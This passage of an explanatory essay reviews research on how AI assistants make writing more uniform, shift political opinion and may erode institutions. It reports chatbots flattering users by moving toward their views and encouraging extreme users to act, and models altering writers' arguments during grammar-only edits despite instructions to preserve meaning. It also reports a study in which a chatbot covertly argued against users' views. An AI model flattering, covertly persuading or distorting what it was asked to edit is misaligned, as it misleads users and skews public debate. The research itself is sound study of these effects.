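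People who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about the rest, because it is about values. Some would accept a narrower debate in return for fewer false beliefs about vaccines, while others would accept more error to keep unpopular views in circulation. Someone who thinks citizens should work out their politics for themselves might object to the experts' growing influence even if the experts were always right.

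## Whether assistants make writing and ideas more alike

Loss of variety is one of the easier diffuse harms to measure, because researchers can compare what people write with and without an assistant. Assistants could make writing more alike in style or in content, meaning its ideas, claims and arguments. They could also make people's opinions more alike, though someone can hand in a bland essay and still hold a strong view. Research on writing mostly measures style and content.

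### The story experiment

Much of the later research cites *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote unaided. Some of the others could ask the language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Of those with access to GPT-4, 88% asked at least once. Another 600 people then each rated six stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

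Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which measured roughly how publishable a story was, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had scored high gained almost nothing.

To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that software can compare it with other texts. On a 100-point scale, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to its group's average, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. Each shift was about a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which was 8.1 points.

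Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI but writers together produce a narrower range of stories. The experiment supports both claims, but it doesn't show that anyone was worse off. The raters enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more, though each rater read only six stories, which were probably too few to make them tire of a repeated idea, as an editor reading hundreds might.

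### Style outside the laboratory

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) looked for the same effect in more than 880,000 texts. To find trends over time, the researchers took Reddit stories, local news articles from the site Patch and abstracts of computer science papers, starting in 2018. They scored the complexity of the writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month.

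After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance declined in all three collections. A rise in the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI predicted later falls in variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before the release, but their variance fell faster afterward.

Because other things also changed after 2022, Sourati and colleagues tested the effect directly by having three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity mostly fell, with significant reductions of 21–50%, although it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Overall meaning hardly changed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

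This is good evidence that AI rewriting makes style more uniform, but the models are several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

### When the argument changes too

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found larger changes. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, an assistant to use however they liked. About half of the 55 used it only lightly, for information or criticism, or not at all. This half's essays were about as varied as those of the 45 people without an assistant.

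The other 27 had the assistant write much of the text. Their essays clustered together, and the share that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people without an assistant. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with the result. Pessimists about markets would expect users to stay satisfied despite noticing such losses.

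However, these 27 people chose to rely on the assistant. They may already have cared less about the question, and might have written blander essays without it. A neutral essay also doesn't show that its writer has become neutral.

A second test avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised their draft after reading an expert's comments on it. The researchers then had three newer models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that took most of the essays in the same direction.

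This happened to some extent even when the models' only instruction was to correct grammar. One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar correction reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Sourati and colleagues' finding that rewriting preserves meaning, because an essay can stay very similar overall when one decisive sentence changes. That sentence may matter more than all the rest to a reader who wants to know which side the writer is on.

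### Whether different models give the same answers

If rival assistants gave different answers, people could restore some variety by using different ones. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues argue that models from different companies are too similar for this. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, which described time as a river or as a weaver. Answers to other open-ended requests were also very similar, and different models sometimes produced identical text.

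*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence is weaker than this suggests. *Artificial Hivemind* treats a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. It compares answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ.

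Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that used different ideas to respond to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, about 61% scored above 0.8. The models do seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

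Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the description of two groups, because most of the answers fall into one. Jiang's team shared answers from 43 models with them, and 90% of those answers compared time to a river, while only 3% compared it to weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models.

Neither team has a good comparison with people, who might also choose a river very often, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the supposedly human answers.

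*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports a similar pattern for knowledge questions. When a question has many valid answers, leading models often keep returning to a few standard ones. This makes switching assistants a weaker check on providers, because a user who is tired of one assistant's standard answer may get the same answer from its competitor.

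### The range of facts people see

The evidence on facts is more encouraging. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 AI systems. The study, led from the University of Copenhagen, split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. It then calculated an effective number of claims for each system and topic:

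exp(−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of claims in group *i*. A system that makes two claims equally often scores 2. If it makes one of them 90% of the time, it scores about 1.4, because the second claim rarely appears.

Newer systems generally scored higher than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest average of the systems, at 2,621, but the web pages from a Google search scored 3,110, making them 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says that GPT-5 is 18.7% less varied than search, but its score is only about 16% lower.

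Wright and colleagues also found that systems gave more varied answers when they drew on retrieved web pages, and that larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries they checked, answers in English on country-specific topics matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language Wikipedia.

The comparison with search uses up to 40 pages per topic, and few people read that many. Someone who opens only the first result may see fewer claims than someone who asks an assistant several questions. The score also counts false claims toward variety, so some of search's lead could come from errors. Despite these limits, the upward trend is evidence against the idea that assistants must keep getting narrower.

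### Why users settle for something ordinary

In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) explain that people might knowingly accept text that isn't quite what they wanted because the improvement may not be worth the effort of telling an assistant exactly what they want.

Suppose residents writing to the council about the bypass differ in how bluntly they like to express themselves. Call a resident's preferred bluntness θ. Across the town, θ follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The assistant knows the curve but not the resident, so without instructions it writes at the average, μ. Instructions give it a signal *s*, which is θ plus some noise, and it then produces

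*ws* + (1 − *w*)μ, where *w* = σ²/(σ² + σ<sub>U</sub>²).

The noise has variance σ<sub>U</sub>². A careful explanation reduces the noise, so the assistant gives more weight to what the resident said and less to the average. The resident chooses how much to explain by minimizing

the expected squared distance between the text and θ, plus λ × [−½ ln(1 − *w*)].

The part in square brackets measures how much information the resident conveys, and λ is the effort of conveying it. The resident can also write the comment alone and get exactly θ, with a fixed effort Γ.

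The table gives results from these equations when σ, λ and Γ are all 1.

| How far the resident's taste is from the average | What the resident does | How far the finished text is from the average, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default text | 0 |
| 1.2 | Gives some instructions | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | Writes it alone | 2.0 |

With these values, about 61% of residents accept the default, 24% give instructions and 15% write alone. The assistant most changes the text of people with mildly unusual tastes, because the default fits them poorly but just well enough that they keep it. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the assistant, the finished texts vary less than people's tastes do.

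Nobody in the model is fooled or badly served, yet the council hears a narrower range of voices than the town contains.

The model partly supports optimism about markets. Users benefit when they can explain what they want more easily, so companies have a commercial reason to help them do so, for example by letting an assistant remember a person's preferences. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the share of residents who accept the default from 61% to 34%, so a feature that users want for themselves would also preserve variety for everyone else.

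Castro and colleagues also simulate what happens if each new assistant learns from the text that people produced with the last one. When everyone uses the assistant, variety keeps shrinking in a "death spiral". When people can also work alone, those with the most unusual tastes eventually give up on the assistant, and their writing makes the next one more varied. Others then come back to it, and the cycle can start again. Each simulated assistant learns only from the latest round of text, but real developers can keep training on older writing, which should slow any decline.

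### Ways to keep variety

In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, paying people for originality made their assisted writing more varied. This suggests that variety depends on how people use an assistant as well as on what it offers them. Abdulhai and colleagues' findings suggest the same, because light users' writing stayed varied without any special incentive.

Small changes to a request can help too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings across twelve topics and fifteen models. One, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance, so much of the extra variety may be in how the answers were phrased. Schaeffer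 and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were better.

A provider could add such wording automatically. But it would have to want to, and if users rated the more surprising answers lower, selection by user approval would favor leaving the wording out.

Another option is to give people more than one assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one on mathematics and one on writing, with 562 participants across both. In the writing experiment, people wrote essays with no AI, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. AI help improved the essays, and people with two assistants kept a wider range of ideas than those with one.

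The two assistants also ran on different models, so it isn't clear whether the roles or the models made the difference. Getting more suggestions from one model may not be enough to make writing more varied. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could request five ideas wrote stories that were nearly as alike as those of writers who could request only one.

### When sameness does harm

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make the broadest case for concern in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2026 as an opinion article. They argue that groups solve problems better when their members differ in language, perspective and reasoning, and that assistants threaten all three kinds of difference. Models learn to predict likely text, which favours common expressions and ideas, and training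 on people's preferences can narrow the output further. Sourati and colleagues also worry that the step-by-step reasoning of many models will discourage more intuitive approaches.

If variety helps groups solve problems, the harm depends on which kind of variety is lost. The evidence of loss is strongest for style, which probably matters least for solving problems. Two engineers can describe very different bridge designs in the same style. A more uniform style could help people who have good ideas but write awkwardly.

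Losing stylistic variety still has some drawbacks. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues found that software was worse at guessing a writer's age, personality or politics after a model had rewritten the text. Psychologists use cues in people's writing to study them and to look for signs of depression. But employers and governments can use the same cues to discriminate against people or monitor them, so some writers may be glad to lose these cues.

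A narrower range of content is more worrying, especially where institutions rely on independent judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. A detector classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the rules prohibited such reviews. The researchers compared human and AI-generated reviews of about 9,000 papers that had both. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher on average, and focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at a larger scale.

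Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may differ from those who don't, and the detector can make mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show that the conference accepted worse papers. But having several reviewers helps a conference partly because each may notice something the others miss. A reviewer who lets an assistant do the work saves hours, while a missed flaw mostly harms the paper's readers.

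## Whether assistants make political opinions more alike or shift them together

People who write alike can still disagree, so the effect of assistants on political opinion has to be studied separately from their effect on writing. Assistants could make people's views more alike, move the average view in one direction, or push political groups further apart, and any of these can happen without the others.

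Suppose two farmers and two shopkeepers rate the planned bypass from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). The ratings in this table are invented, and the spread is their standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.

| | Farmers | Shopkeepers | Average | Spread | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 5 | 2.2 | 4 |
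| Opinions grow more alike | 3.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.1 | 2 |
| The average moves one way | 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| The groups move apart | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 5 | 3.2 | 6 |

The spread can also rise while the gap stays the same, if farmers disagree more with other farmers and shopkeepers with other shopkeepers.

The evidence is strongest for a shift in average political opinion. Conversations with assistants change people's views, and rival models often shift them in similar directions. There is much less evidence that opinions are growing more alike, and little so far that assistants are driving political groups apart. The shifts seem to be small in ordinary use.

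### A comparison with deliberation

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they receive balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the results of such polls to judge the influence of AI. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change someone's mind. If assistants move opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to think their influence is benign.

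Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to an AI model, and rated them again. Each person got one of six models at random: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel.

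The political conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views. The typical rating moved by 0.94 points on questions about US policy and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These figures count movement in either direction, and people's answers vary a little between any two surveys, so average opinion moved less.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. It held when Hewitt and colleagues separated people by party and by initial views. The six models' effects on opinion did not detectably differ.

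The spread of opinion, however, rose after the AI conversations, by 0.11 points on US policy and 0.10 on chatbots, whereas deliberation in the original polls had reduced it by 0.13 points. The rise was significant compared with the same people's earlier answers, but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). So the experiment is weak evidence that AI conversations make opinions more varied, and it does not support the idea that they make opinions more alike.

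Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. The AI conversations left it almost unchanged; it rose by 0.03, which could easily be chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, though they did not test this. Someone in a discussion group meets people who disagree, while an assistant may go along with what its user already thinks.

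If these results hold up, the shift in average opinion may be a diffuse benefit, because it moves people towards views that citizens reach after hearing evidence and arguments. But a matching direction doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. People can also dispute the standard, since somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing material for a deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and several other issues because the facts had changed since the polls, and those may be the issues on which people most fear a biased assistant. A single conversation also can't show what years of use would do.

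### Moderate answers and flattering ones

Two other tests from March 2026 seem to contradict each other. Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* examined Williams's prediction that assistants would return influence to experts. It used tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and social beliefs to test which way popular chatbots steer political conversations. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

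All the chatbots steered people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating effect remained after adjusting for sycophancy and for political differences between the chatbots' users, and that it held on average even when the chatbot had information about which side the user was on.

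*AI Pandering* (2026) found that chatbots adapted to their users instead. Its researchers had language models play people with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots inferred it. They recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. In 60–90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view. The effect was strongest with extreme users, and chatbots sometimes encouraged them to act on their views.

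The findings conflict partly because the tests measured different things. Burn-Murdoch compared where a conversation led with the user's starting position, while *AI Pandering* looked at how the chatbot's own answers changed to suit the user. A chatbot can adapt its answers to users and still draw them towards more moderate views. Suppose it would normally give an answer at 5 on the bypass scale, but gives a 6.5 to a user at 9 and a 3.5 to a user at 1. Each answer is closer to the user's view than a 5 would be, but still more moderate than what the user believes. If both users move a little towards what they hear, their opinions grow more alike, even though they have heard different accounts of the bypass.

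If the chatbot moved all the way to the user's position, it would stop moderating, and the cases in which it encouraged action suggest that this sometimes happens. The two tests also differed in subject matter, since Burn-Murdoch averaged over many policy questions, whereas *AI Pandering* used three subjects on which Americans disagree about basic facts. Both tests describe how chatbots behave in conversation, so they can't show how much real people's opinions change afterwards.

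Assistants may also be able to infer simulated users' politics more easily than real users'. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a research centre at Princeton, used the accounts of 160 real ChatGPT users in five states just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each person asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Comparing each person's answers separates the effect of memory from other differences between users. The post's main conclusion is that the answer "depends on who's asking", although different answers aren't necessarily more flattering.

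The effect may also depend on a user's friends. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Language models played all the people, who exchanged views over several rounds and in some cases consulted an assistant. An assistant told to stay neutral had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because similar people would otherwise have kept reinforcing one another's views. When the assistant was told to agree or disagree with its users, giving it their personal profiles made it more influential. Grisold and Schneider present these results as hypotheses to test on real people.

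### How small edits could add up

An assistant can also influence people who never talk to it, by changing what their friends and neighbours write. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine language models from five families to turn people's arguments on 13 contested topics into social media posts, or to improve posts that people had written on those topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

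The models changed the opinions anyway. Tsirtsis and colleagues' main analysis excluded edits that switched sides, since a writer would probably notice and reject them. Among the remaining edits to existing posts, Gemma 3 12B pushed opinion towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it pushed the other way. Other models, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, showed broadly similar patterns.

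Some of this may reflect a tendency to word things favourably rather than a political leaning. The posts Gemma edited came from a collection that covers both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a left-wing or right-wing bias would be unlikely to help both. Such a tendency could still shift debate, because it would benefit whoever is proposing something.

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to find these biases. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the direction of their edits (r = 0.41). When asked about atheism, the models gave positive answers, but their edits tended to shift other people's posts against it.

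To see what such edits could do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, people combine their original opinion with the opinions that they read in other people's posts:

new opinion = *s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the posts they read

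The weight *s* measures stubbornness. If a writer's true opinion is *x*, their post expresses *x* without AI and *f*(*x*) with AI.

For example, let *f*(*x*) = 0.9*x* + 0.07. This leaves an opinion of 0.7 unchanged and moves every other opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.7. Let *s* be 0.2, and let the average opinion start at 0.5. One edit moves the average opinion expressed in posts from 0.5 to 0.52. In the first round, people put a weight of 0.2 on their original opinions and 0.8 on the edited posts, so the new average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. They then write posts based on their new opinions, and the AI edits those too.

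| Round | Average opinion people hold |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 0.555 |
| Long run | 0.557 |

The average settles where another round would no longer change it:

*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.07), so *x* = 0.156/0.28 ≈ 0.557

The total shift is about 0.057, nearly three times the effect of a single edit. It levels off because people keep giving some weight to their original opinions.

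The result depends heavily on stubbornness (*s*), the weight people give to their original view. If *s* is 0.5, the long-run shift is 0.018, slightly less than the shift from one edit. If *s* is 0.05, the shift is 0.131. With this editing rule, the network amplifies the bias only when *s* is below about 0.47.

The same example shows how average opinion can shift without opinions becoming more alike. Suppose half the population starts at 0.3 and half at 0.7, and everyone reads everyone else equally. Without AI, the two halves end up at 0.46 and 0.54, because they influence each other. With AI, they end up at about 0.517 and 0.597. Both halves are more in favour than they would be without AI, but the gap between them is 0.08 in both cases.

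The calculation makes several assumptions that real life won't meet exactly:

- Everyone uses the same AI for every post, and its bias never changes.
- Everyone is equally stubborn, and nobody has more influence overall than anyone else.
- Readers take edited posts at face value, even if they know that AI polished them.
- No news, campaign or personal experience intervenes.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They used editing patterns measured from Gemma, and in one set of runs 60% of users had it edit their posts. The long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one round of edits. It was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. The users' opinions and the way they updated them were simulated, and nobody has yet measured this amplification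 on a working platform.

A separate experiment shows that a company can create or remove such a bias with one line of instructions that users don't see while reading. On X, users can press a button to have Grok explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to have Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's statements backed the posts opposing abortion rights about 24 percentage points more often than they backed the others. The researchers traced this mainly to an instruction to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts were from 2016 and covered a single issue, so the experiment is weak evidence about Grok's politics in general.

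### How much opinion moves in ordinary use

Most experiments on AI persuasion put people into a political conversation they might never have started. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for an eight-week study. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

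Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users stay for an argument about politics.

This is the best evidence against a large effect from ordinary use. The chatbot was trying to persuade people, so an unintended bias would probably have a smaller effect. Even if discussion among friends multiplied the effect by 2.9, as in the worked network example, the total would be only about 0.1 standard deviations.

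A small effect can matter when it pushes everyone in the same direction. If support for a policy rises by 1 point across a country and opposition falls by 1 point, the margin changes by 2 points, which is enough to decide a close referendum. The experiment didn't test a push in one direction, because its chatbot argued against whatever each user believed. The chatbot's effects on supporters and opponents would therefore partly cancel out. The experiment also covered only one policy and lasted eight weeks, while people may use assistants for decades and on many subjects.

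Whether small effects build up depends partly on how long they last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for assigned positions on British political issues. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a regular user might have another conversation before the effect of the last one had fully faded.

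People can also become less sure of an opinion without giving it up. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could make them more confident. This is a reason to doubt that agreeable chatbots are making users more certain of their opinions. However, the experiment tested deliberate persuasion, and years of casual agreement might have a different effect.

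*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion in the real world, even though the best models now out-persuade expert humans in studies and any political campaign or intelligence agency can use them. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to expect sudden, dramatic changes in public opinion, but a weaker reason to rule out a slight bias across millions of conversations, because no campaign would be behind it and observers could easily mistake its effects for an ordinary political trend.

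### Whether opinions could get stuck

A small influence could have lasting effects if assistants learn from the people they influence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn beliefs from people and repeat them to users, the users become more confident in those beliefs, and the models then learn from the users. They argue that a whole population could eventually settle on a false belief that is hard to correct with new evidence.

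In their mathematical model, each user gathers evidence about some unknown quantity and also consults a shared assistant. The assistant forms its view from what the users believe. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions, and so they count the same evidence twice. Let *a* be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight that each user gives to the assistant's. With *n* users, the group is certain to reach the truth eventually if

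*n* × *a* × *b* ≤ 1.

Above that threshold, the double counting grows faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, values of *a* and *b* slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

The threshold is probably harder to cross than it looks with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues point out that the weights would probably shrink as the group grew, since nobody trusts each of five million strangers as much as a friend. The model also leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking, and any knowledge the assistant gets from elsewhere. It shows how a belief could become stuck, but not that current assistants are near the threshold.

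Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They studied the ideas in users' own messages, mainly those about morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if the loop was operating, the variety of these ideas should start falling faster when a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one.

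On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes they could examine. When they followed the most active individual users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The overall trends were less consistent, as the variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

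The ideas people mention to a chatbot are also not necessarily opinions they hold. Someone who asks for help with ten essays on religion may bring up the same few ideas each time without changing their beliefs. New versions of a chatbot may also attract new uses. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they call their results early-stage evidence. Lock-in remains a possible long-term danger with a clear mechanism but very little direct support.

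### Whether choosing another assistant would help

Users who worry about political influence may not reduce it much by switching assistants. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, people rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, but the two models' effects on opinions did not detectably differ.

Burn-Murdoch found more difference between assistants, with Grok pulling to the right of the other chatbots. People may well choose the assistant that leans their way. If conservatives mostly used Grok and progressives mostly used its rivals, the biases might roughly cancel out in the national average, while the two camps heard different accounts of the same events.

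## Whether assistants weaken public deliberation and trust in institutions

Assistants could change how people reason together even if they changed no one's opinions. Public deliberation works when citizens hear one another's reasons and officials can tell what citizens want. It also needs courts, universities, newspapers and councils that people trust enough to accept decisions they dislike. Experiments show that AI can both distort and help the exchange of reasons, but it is much less clear whether assistants reduce trust in institutions.

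### How AI might wear institutions down

The most sweeping warning is *How AI Destroys Institutions*, in which the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the norms and values that people share in a field such as medicine, education or law. Hospitals, universities and courts are organizations that put those norms into practice. By this definition, a university could keep its staff, students and buildings while higher education decayed as an institution because people no longer believed in its purpose or competence.

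Hartzog and Silbey think AI erodes expertise. People pass know-how to each other, for example when one employee takes over another's job and adapts what they learned to new circumstances. If AI does the work, newcomers don't learn it and experienced staff get out of practice. Someone also has to spend time finding and fixing the AI's mistakes.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI short-circuits decisions. When officials have to give reasons, people can challenge them, and a challenge may show that a rule needs changing. They imagine a tax authority telling someone that they owe $100,000 because a new AI system found the debt, although nobody in the government knows exactly how. The taxpayer would have no reasoning to dispute. Judges have already started using generative AI. Avery (2026) reports that Colin Birss, a British Court of Appeal judge, publicly described using it to help draft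 judicial opinions in 2023.

Hartzog and Silbey's third concern is isolation. Institutions need people who can put up with disagreement, and people learn this by dealing with one another. An assistant that flatters its users gives them less practice. Hartzog and Silbey draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of social capital, meaning social networks and the habit of helping others without expecting an immediate return. They fear that people will have fewer chances to build it as more shopping, teaching and conversation move to AI.

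Hartzog and Silbey think most of AI's damage to democratic institutions comes from AI that works exactly as intended, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. Many of their examples have an obvious victim rather than a diffuse effect on society, such as someone facing a $100,000 bill, who has every reason to complain. They also include facial recognition and automated decision systems, which a government or company usually chooses for other people. Isolation is a better example of a harm that users have no reason to punish, because a person who asks an assistant instead of a neighbour gets a good answer even though the neighbourhood loses a conversation.

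### What their evidence can bear

Hartzog and Silbey rely mainly on sociological theory, news reports and a few surveys. In one survey, workers described colleagues who had sent them "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Half saw the sender as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy. In another survey, half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. These answers suggest that AI can strain relationships inside an organization, but they are far from enough to show that a profession or a university system is collapsing.

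Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work (the Indisputably blog post *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints his abstract). Real courts and universities often fall short of that ideal. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help at all.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, suggests that the two sides also differ about caution. Perlman wants to weigh harms against benefits for each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as saying that the threat is too catastrophic and irreversible for that. But a precautionary argument still needs some reason to think that irreversible damage is likely, and an example in their own paper shows that institutions can sometimes foresee a dependence and avoid it. When companies offered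 law schools cheap access to legal databases in exchange for training students to use them, the schools built free public collections of legal materials.

Perlman is right about the baseline, and Hartzog and Silbey's evidence supports a list of risks better than a prediction that AI will destroy institutions. But Perlman's example of people without lawyers is disputed. Markovic, in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, expects AI to become an important source of legal help for poorer people, but calls the hope that it will fix unequal access to justice oversimplistic. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that the result of a lawsuit often depends on which side argues better. If both sides get better tools, the result may be no cheaper for either.

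Legal help from assistants could also cause diffuse harm even when it works. Arbel (2025) explains that judges and legislatures have often responded to a flood of cases by tightening procedures and narrowing people's rights. If assistants help thousands more people bring reasonable claims, each claimant benefits. But if judges and legislatures respond as they have before, everyone will have weaker rights, including people who never sue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a similar problem for government agencies, where staff could be unable to read a million coherent submissions that break no rules.

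### What readers see in assisted writing

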